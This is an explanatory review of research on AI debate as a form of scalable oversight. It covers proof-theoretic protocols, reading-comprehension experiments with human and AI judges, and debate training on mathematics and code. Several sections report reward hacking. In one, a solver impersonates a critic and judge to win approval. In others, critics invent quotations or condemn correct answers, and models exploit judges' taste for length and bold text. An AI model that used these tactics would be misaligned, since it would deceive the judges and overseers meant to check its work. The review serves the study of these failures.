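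Some steps require judgment however finely the debaters divide the argument. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, yet existing protocols rely on one person to judge each part correctly. Dividing the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of such research.

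The judge's errors do more damage than their frequency suggests, because the opponent chooses which step to dispute. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject one sound step in every thousand. If the disputed step were picked at random, an honest Alice would lose only 0.1% of debates. But a sound argument of a million steps contains about a thousand that the judge would reject, and if Bob can predict even one of them, he can win every time by disputing it.

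*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests letting Bob overwrite the human answers to a limited fraction of questions, so that Alice can win only with an argument that still holds up with that many errors. A reader objected that Bob might be able to overwrite every answer relevant to a given topic, because those answers may be a small share of the total. Alice would also lose with an argument of a million steps that all have to be right, because Bob would need to overwrite only one.

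Finally, bits are a poor measure of a person's time. A judge who looks up gate 734,201 already knows what kind of gate it is and which two gates feed into it, and the theory leaves the work of learning this out of its count. A lawyer who looks up step 40 of an argument may have to read three schedules to see what the step relies on. A mathematician directed to a lemma on page 1729 could need all afternoon to read it, however short the reference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models show the predicted saving.

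### When Bob cannot find the error

Cross-examination needs only one check because Bob knows where the error is. If he had to guess, his chance of finding a single bad step among a million would be one in a million. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work out how many human judgments are needed when Bob understands the structure of an argument but does not know which parts are false. A judgment here means a person's answer to one small question, rather than a single bit.

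In their protocol, Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob first checks how many errors it would take to overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion. The debate continues with that subclaim, and after a fixed number of levels a person judges the last subclaim.

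Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper would overturn it, and his chance could be as low as one in 50. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive. As in prover-estimator debate, this objection can also defeat an honest Alice, even if her 50 papers are all sound.

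Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity using fractional block sensitivity, which they show is equivalent to the stability measure ρ in prover-estimator debate. The sensitivity is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. If each division has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the debate goes down d levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is one in 64. The debaters can repeat the process, and each run ends with one human judgment. 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

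Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, able to ask people questions but not to inspect how they reach their answers. For an argument with these figures, their lower bound is 58 judgments for a verdict that is right 95% of the time. They call the protocol instance-optimal because the limit applies to each question, given the best available way of dividing it up, and not only to the hardest questions.

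The lower bound includes any human judgments Bob asks for while looking for a flaw, so it doesn't conflict with cross-examination, in which Bob already knows the answers. Li and colleagues note that the 2023 protocol could use just one human judgment, but the computation would then grow with the size of the whole tree of subclaims, which is usually far too much computation.

This still improves on prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. In the new protocol, each debater does best by being honest and following the rules, whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, instead of on average over many questions.

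If an argument's conclusion would hold despite some errors, the judge may not need an opponent to find them. Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who checks a sample of the human judgments behind it. If the answer would hold despite errors in a fraction ε of those judgments, the number of judgments to check is proportional to 1/ε in the version that needs the fewest checks, so halving ε doubles that number. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the judge may have to check them all. An opponent who can find the one error saves the judge the most work in these cases.

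Li and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the human answers are correct, and repeating the debate makes human mistakes more damaging. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound claims at random, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of getting through 191 runs without a false rejection. The rules could allow her a few failures, but distinguishing her from a liar would then take more runs and more of the judge's time.

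## Reading tests in which judges see only short speeches and quotations

Theorists can work out how little a judge needs to read when both debaters play perfectly. Researchers have mostly used stories to test how well judges do with short speeches from imperfect debaters.

These tests usually use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the standard test, two debaters read the story and argue for different answers. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the debaters' speeches and the passages they quote, but can't read the rest of the story.

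Several of the experiments use only the harder questions. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got these wrong, while everyone who read it without a time limit got them right. The judge chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a guess is right half the time.

Careful readers agree on the answer, so a judge's accuracy is a reasonable measure of decision fidelity. But the judge reads the whole debate, so these tests measure what a debate leaves out of a document. A summary of a debate may leave out different things.

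### Two early tests without a gain

In the earliest of these experiments, judges could see the story for only 90 seconds. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The writers also picked one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The 194 judges worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

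Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not help further. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

The judges may not have paid the arguments much attention. Their median time was 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 seconds without, although most people would need over half a minute to read two full-length arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

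Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so this preference did not help judges choose correctly, but it is a reason for experimenters to cap the length of speeches.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals to an earlier design in which the two sides wrote independently and neither answered the other. They also chose the better half of a trial group as judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference small enough to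 be chance. The rest of their responses were wrong answers or abstentions. Paying judges to abstain when unsure did not make the arguments more useful.

### Hiding the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could read only the parts of a story that debaters quoted. The 19 participants, most of them students on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted verbatim passages so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced their score.

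The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. By the end of a debate, they had seen 3.5% of the story on average. The researchers estimated that even a perfect reader would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Relying on the debate instead of the story therefore lowered the judges' accuracy by perhaps eight or nine percentage points.

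When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In debates, GPT-4 supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted had already been quoted.

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes tests that used AI models as both debaters and judge. Two copies of a model based on the company's Claude 2 each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. They could quote as much of the story as they liked. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

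On 500 questions held out of training, the judge was right 73.1% of the time before the researchers trained it and the debaters, and 77.7% afterward. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, so the arguments added at most 11 percentage points. The judge may have scored this high without arguments because the wording of some answers hinted at whether they were correct. The model may also have seen some of the stories during its original training, a risk that Michael and colleagues raised about using GPT-4 as a judge.

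In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters with both human and AI judges. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, so a transcript could be at most 900 words long. A consultant could use 300 words per speech, which kept the totals equal. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each speech and used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive.

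Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so AI judges lost about 17 points by seeing only the short debate. The researchers did not test people with the full story but expected them to score at least 89%. If that estimate is about right, the human loss was much smaller.

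In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an AI debater by having it argue against copies of itself. An AI judge was right nine percentage points more often in debates than in ordinary consultancies, both on easier questions (82.5% versus 73.5%) and on harder ones (65.7% versus 56.7%).

### Why the later tests came out better

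Michael and colleagues gave three possible reasons why their debates worked and the two earlier experiments did not. Their debates could continue as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not look at the story.

Later experiments count against the first two. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues found that people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read a finished transcript. Anthropic's judge beat the question-only baseline after reading single arguments by debaters who never answered each other.

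Hiding the story from judges is the most convincing explanation. A judge with 90 seconds to search the story could answer about two thirds of the questions correctly without a debate, which left the debaters little to add. When the story was hidden, most judges began with little more than a guess, and almost anything true and relevant could help them.

Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, whereas the later researchers mainly compared debate with consultancy or with no help. If debate helped judges only by supplying good quotations, it would have shown a benefit in the later experiments but not in the earlier one.

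The debaters' skill probably mattered too. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of AI debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This could explain why debate beat consultancy with Khan and colleagues' selected speeches but not with GPT-4's speeches in the earlier experiment. All these debaters are now old models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would choose evidence.

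### Evidence that nobody quoted

Judges made many of their remaining errors because they never saw important passages. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Each percentage is based on only about 25 cases, but Khan and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI debates. The most common cause of error in those debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

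If nobody quotes a piece of evidence, a judge who sees only extracts cannot tell whether the text contains it. An opponent can supply a missing passage only after noticing it and seeing why it matters. The quotation limit was probably not the main obstacle for the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, who together used an average of 362 of the 500 characters they could quote per round.

In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates, the judge stopped after the opening speeches, before either side had answered the other. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. More rounds might have prevented some of the errors made by stopping early, but might also have given judges more chances to miss a clear argument.

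A verified quotation can still mislead. One of the debates that Anthropic published is about where a character called Dan takes another called Blote. The correct answer is a prison, but one debater had to argue for a time-machine factory. That debater quoted Dan telling Blote that a building made and sold time machines. The quotation is genuine, but Dan was tricking Blote.

The other debater quoted a passage in which they pass through a barred door and Dan remarks, "This is where they do time". The software marked this quotation as unverified because it required a close match with the original and treated a harmless copying slip like an invention. A judge that followed its instructions strictly would have disregarded the best evidence for the right answer.

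Two debaters can also draw conflicting conclusions from the same words. One question in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment is about the main concern of an alien ship carrying people. Both debaters quoted the ship's remark that its masters "will be displeased" if its passengers arrive damaged. One took this to mean that the ship had to deliver them unharmed. The other argued that the masters must be bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. A judge without the story can only notice that the second debater quoted no passage that mentions them.

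Other facts are too widely spread to quote. When Parrish and colleagues reviewed the arguments, they found that both sides often had a plausible case on questions about matters such as a story's mood. Michael and colleagues doubted whether a few extracts could convey what an expert has learned from very many examples. Ten quotations from each side might not be enough for an overseer to judge whether the tone of a 200-page report is too confident for its evidence.

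### Debates without a hidden text

In other tests, the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried this with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. According to Carro and colleagues, they found that debate did little better than letting the judge answer the question directly, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. They suggested that models trained to answer questions may be unused to judging debates.

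Carro and colleagues' own 2026 experiments also had no hidden source. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, participants had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had supported only exploratory research. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the subject, and half with a mistaken one, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

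Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debate. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a transcript could be no longer than 600 words. The researchers collected 507 human decisions in five groups. The table shows the share of correct answers at each stage.

| Group | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same statements | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
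| Debate on related statements | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the first group's improvement was statistically significant. The researchers also combined individual verdicts into group votes. When they gave confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which was also significant. Discussion after the debate added little.

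The evidence that debate beats consultancy here is weaker than it first appears. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly at first and 53 did at the end. If all 92 had tossed coins, they would have got at least 53 right about one time in eleven. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead, but a final gap of that size could easily arise by chance with so few people. Chance may also explain some of the debate group's rise from 41.3% if people who didn't know the answer guessed again, since guesses are right half the time on average.

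Confident verdicts were more reliable. People who had read a debate on the statements they were judging were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident. Khan and colleagues found a stronger pattern in their reading test, where the 65% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate. An overseer could use short debates as a first pass and read further when the judge was unsure, though some confident verdicts would still be wrong.

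Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that change was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change.

The researchers also told AI judges to begin with either a correct or a mistaken belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed overall. Among the copies of Claude that started with a mistaken belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

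Every debate capped speeches at 100 words, so the study cannot show how the cap affected judges' answers. With 300 words a turn, the honest debater might have persuaded more of the judges who still answered wrongly, or those judges might have stopped reading.

### Better judgment or missing facts

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. If so, the gains in the hidden-story tests may come mostly from telling the judge what is in the story. The judge would know more after the debate but be no better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

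This view fits the early finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotations helped and arguments did not. It also fits some results from Arnesen and colleagues, who tested a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. Judges' accuracy on easier questions was 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder questions, it was 62.0% and 65.7%. Reading both cases therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant on the easier questions, and for about five points of its lead on the harder ones.

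But the amount of information cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%, yet judges did better after debates. Judges needed the right passages, and an opponent had a reason to find the ones that a dishonest expert left out. Judges may also have trusted a claim more when an informed opponent had failed to refute it, which Michael and colleagues think is why debaters could persuade them while quoting less than consultants did.

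The human results from Carro and colleagues do not settle the question. The experimenters hid no document, but Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew far more about the subjects than the participants did. The participants also lacked facts, and they had no verified quotations to rely on. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, and most of these judges gained little or nothing.

Getting the missing facts helps someone who wants to know what a long document contains, whether or not debate improves the judge's reasoning. It would help less for someone checking a stronger system's proof or plan, who might have every fact and still be unable to follow the argument.

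An experimenter could separate the two effects by hiding the story from all the judges and giving one group the full debates and another only the quotations both sides had picked. Parrish and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their judges could also look at the story. If the two groups were equally accurate, the speeches would be unnecessary, and the quotations could replace the debate and would be shorter and easier to check. If the group with only quotations did worse, the difference would show how much judges gain from the arguments.

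## Word limits on critics in debate training

Most of the reading tests used debaters that had already been trained. Debaters still being trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, including a tendency to favor long speeches. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in their August 2026 experiment on mathematics problems. Their training worked only after they limited how much the critic could write.

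### A solver that learned to persuade

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model attempts a task many times, an AI judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Training may teach the model to fool the judge if that is easier than doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting systematic errors in the reward.

Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, and it got the following problem wrong. A boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and mentions at lunch that letter 8 is done. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The solver answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. The right answer is 704, because letter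 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch.

The solver then filled its solution with comments from an imaginary critic, who "can't find flaws", and an imaginary judge, who praised the logic. The real judge accepted the answer. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

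### Adding a critic

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of a set of problems resembling those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and kept the other half for validation. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they froze, so it could not learn to resist the solver's tricks. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The larger model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

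They compared three formats:

- In the baseline, the solver writes a solution and the judge reads it.
- In a two-part debate, a critic replies to the solution before the judge decides.
- In a three-part debate, the solver also answers the critic.

In each format, the judge decides only whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, which varies less than a single vote. In a fourth run, software replaced the judge and checked the solver's answers against the answer key, which gave the researchers a rough ceiling on performance.

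In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say the critic may lie as long as the solver's answers become more accurate and better behaved, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They want the critic to act like a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

### Measuring a judge that is easier to fool

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a solver is fooling it. Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right. A judge that accepts every solution will be right 75% of the time without detecting a single error. Kenton and colleagues instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

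MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table gives invented figures for three judges assessing the same 100 solutions.

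| Judge | Right, accepted (TP) | Right, rejected (FN) | Wrong, accepted (FP) | Wrong, rejected (TN) | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.54 |
| Fooled by the solver | 74 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Fooled by the critic | 30 | 45 | 1 | 24 | 54% | 0.34 |

The careful judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (60 × 20 − 5 × 15) / √(65 × 75 × 25 × 35), or 1,125 / 2,065, which is about 0.54. The second judge is just as accurate, but it accepts 19 of the 25 wrong solutions. It would also give the solver an average reward of 0.93 instead of 0.65, so training would favour whatever persuaded the judge. MCC is also lower for the third judge, which makes it useful for catching critics that mislead the judge.

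### Two more right answers in a hundred

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with verified answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

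(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

That is about two more right answers in every hundred. The 45% depends on a ceiling from a single training run. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, those two points would be 66% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

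They consider the stability more important than the higher peak, and this seems right. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment is hard to use.

Slower training may explain some of the stability, however. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and only about half of each batch was used to improve solutions. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much the critic contributed. But too little training doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. By about 40% of the way through training, neither side was consistently improving against slightly earlier or later versions of its opponent. The solver also hadn't started using impersonation by the late stages, although it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

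### What happened without a limit

At first, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it quickly won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong ones earn almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

The researchers blame the judge's preference for long text. Parrish and colleagues found the same preference in people in their reading test, but AI judges vary. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24.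 GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, at −0.12.

Soumik did not test Flash Lite, the judge in the debate experiment. One line in the paper also contradicts these scores by stating that all five models preferred the shorter answers, so the result needs an independent check.

Longer answers may sometimes win because they contain more information. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), one earlier analysis attributed their advantage mainly to this. In a critique, the extra text may be extra objections, and a weak judge has to check each one. If the judge wrongly upholds one in twenty baseless objections, a critic who makes ten will defeat a correct solution about 40% of the time. In that case, limiting the number of objections might work as well as limiting the number of words.

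Telling the critic to be honest had little lasting effect. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding lowered its reward. Training also overrode instructions to the solver. A solver told to give convincing wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

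### Fifty, 100 or 150 words

Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They gave the critic the limit in its instructions and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit also applied to the solver's rebuttals, but not to its original solution. Carro and colleagues chose a 100-word limit to suit human attention, whereas Kenton and colleagues needed a limit to stop the critic from winning every debate.

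The critic could examine a solution at any length in its private reasoning, which the word limit did not cover and which neither the judge nor the solver could see. It then had to condense its findings into what was in effect a short summary of its own analysis, and it was rewarded for winning rather than for completeness.

The researchers ran one debate experiment with each limit and a fourth with different instructions for the critic. All four followed a similar course and reached similar peak accuracy, so the researchers pooled them to get the 74.7% figure and did not report a separate result for each limit. With one run per limit, a small difference between the 50-word and 150-word limits could easily be due to chance.

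With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. The researchers report no tests between 150 words and no limit. A judge that is better at ignoring padding might handle much longer critiques.

A word limit does not stop a critic from using bold text or capital letters to sway the judge. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with formatting to the same answer in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. For three of those four, this preference was much stronger than any preference about length. Converting critiques to plain text before the judge reads them would remove some of these tricks without cutting any of the argument.

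Limiting the solver's text was less successful. In a version without a critic, the researchers required the solver to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, hoping that small steps would be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell rapidly, perhaps because the formatting interfered with the solver's mathematics.

### What the critic leaves out

One debate with a 100-word limit shows how a limit might keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, a drawback that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of two quantities, each a sum of ratios, that add up to 8. The solver's answer was about 15.86, which required one of the sums to be about 3.62.

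The critic correctly replied that the sum could not be 3.62 (the true minimum is about 15.97), but it gave no proof and spent about a third of its words repeating that the answer was wrong. The judge had to check the claim on its own, and wrote well over a thousand words doing so. A short proof was available. For the sum to be 3.62, all three of its ratios would have to be equal. They multiply to 1, so each would be 1 and the sum would be 3.

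The short critique left more of the work to the judge. This judge managed it, but a weaker one might not have. The word limit was only partly to blame for the missing proof, because the critic used some of its words to repeat its verdict.

Finding a bad step does not settle the verdict, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. The judge may also have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. Under cross-examination, it could stop after checking the disputed step.

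A longer explanation might not have persuaded the judge either. In a separate test, the researchers trained critics using the answer key. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but were slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to sway.

To test more directly how much information a word limit removes, researchers could take a critic trained with a 100-word limit, ask it to explain the same objection in 500 words, and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions. Comparing training runs cannot show the loss exactly, because each limit produces a different critic. The loss would probably vary by subject. A critic can often identify a wrong equation in one sentence, but might need several quotations and some explanation to show that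 a long policy report is unbalanced.

### When more text helps

The researchers also tested a weaker judge by switching off Flash Lite's private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question.

The weakened judge was most reliable when the solver could reply to these claims, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with the solution alone. With a rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as in two-part debates with the ordinary judge. Early tests with the ordinary judge found no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

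The rebuttals had faults too. The solver learned to use bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics. For this judge, a second short speech was worth the extra reading because it could expose a false statement in the first. Software could catch the invented quotations with less effort by checking them against the solution, as it did in the reading tests.

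### A critic that fooled its judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). In both experiments, one model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker judge, and the solver became more accurate. But in the Wells experiment, the critic learned to condemn both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

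The solver could still improve because training compared several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, right solutions receive more reward on average. A solver can therefore learn from a judge that rejects most right solutions, at least for a while.

Kenton and colleagues think the main difference was the difficulty of the task. The other team's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems and judge the solutions well. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 575 words. A critic with little left to learn about the mathematics may gain more by learning to manipulate the judge.

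The limits on length may matter as much. The Wells experiment applied its 768-token limit separately to private reasoning and to each speech. Its critic had little room to reason, but it could write nearly four times as much as DeepMind's critic could under its loosest limit. DeepMind's critic had no limit on the length of its reasoning.

The judges also differed. The Wells team used Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic's tactics became established more slowly when a copy of the stronger Qwen model judged. Speaking last probably helped the critic, but that alone cannot explain the contrast, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the two-part debates.

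The experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the word limit. DeepMind's runs without a limit are better evidence that length matters, although they were preliminary and the researchers give few details. Carro and colleagues, who cite both experiments, still consider it an open challenge to prevent debaters from exploiting the judge.

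## How weak judges use a critic's speech in code and logic tasks

A good critique helps only if the judge knows how to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines how weaker models use critiques to judge answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The study used existing models to write the critiques and did not train any models.

The experiments used five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model acted as both proposer and critic. The proposer answered the problem and defended its answer. The critic decided whether the answer was right and argued for that view, so it could agree with the proposer, and neither had to argue against its own assessment. The weaker model, acting as judge, saw the problem and the answer and labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

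The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, which uses hidden tests to decide whether a program works. The 120 puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the next grid exactly. Some judges were far weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

The judge read one of four texts:

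- the answer alone
- a consultancy, with the answer and two speeches by the proposer defending it
- a short debate, with the answer and the critic's opening assessment
- a full debate, which adds two rounds of speeches by both sides

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which, like MCC, penalises a judge that accepts everything. It is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers:

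F1 (right answers) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 (wrong answers) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Suppose 75 of 100 programs work. A judge that accepts all 100 has an F1 score of 0.86 on working programs and 0 on faulty ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.43. A judge that accepts 60 of the working programs and 5 of the faulty ones also has an F1 score of 0.86 on working programs, but it has 0.67 on faulty ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.76.

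### Where the critic helped

The table shows how much higher the judge scored with a full debate than with a consultancy, in hundredths of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
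| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The top three gains are statistically significant. The bottom two results could easily be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

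Debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. When Opus 4.5 judged logic puzzles from the answer alone, it rejected a right grid in 21.0% of puzzles and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. In consultancy, where it also read the proposer's explanation, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% but wrongful acceptances rose to 27.7%, because a good explanation makes any answer look better. Adding a critic lowered wrongful acceptances to 18.5% and kept wrongful rejections low. Reducing wrongful acceptances is more valuable in training, since a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

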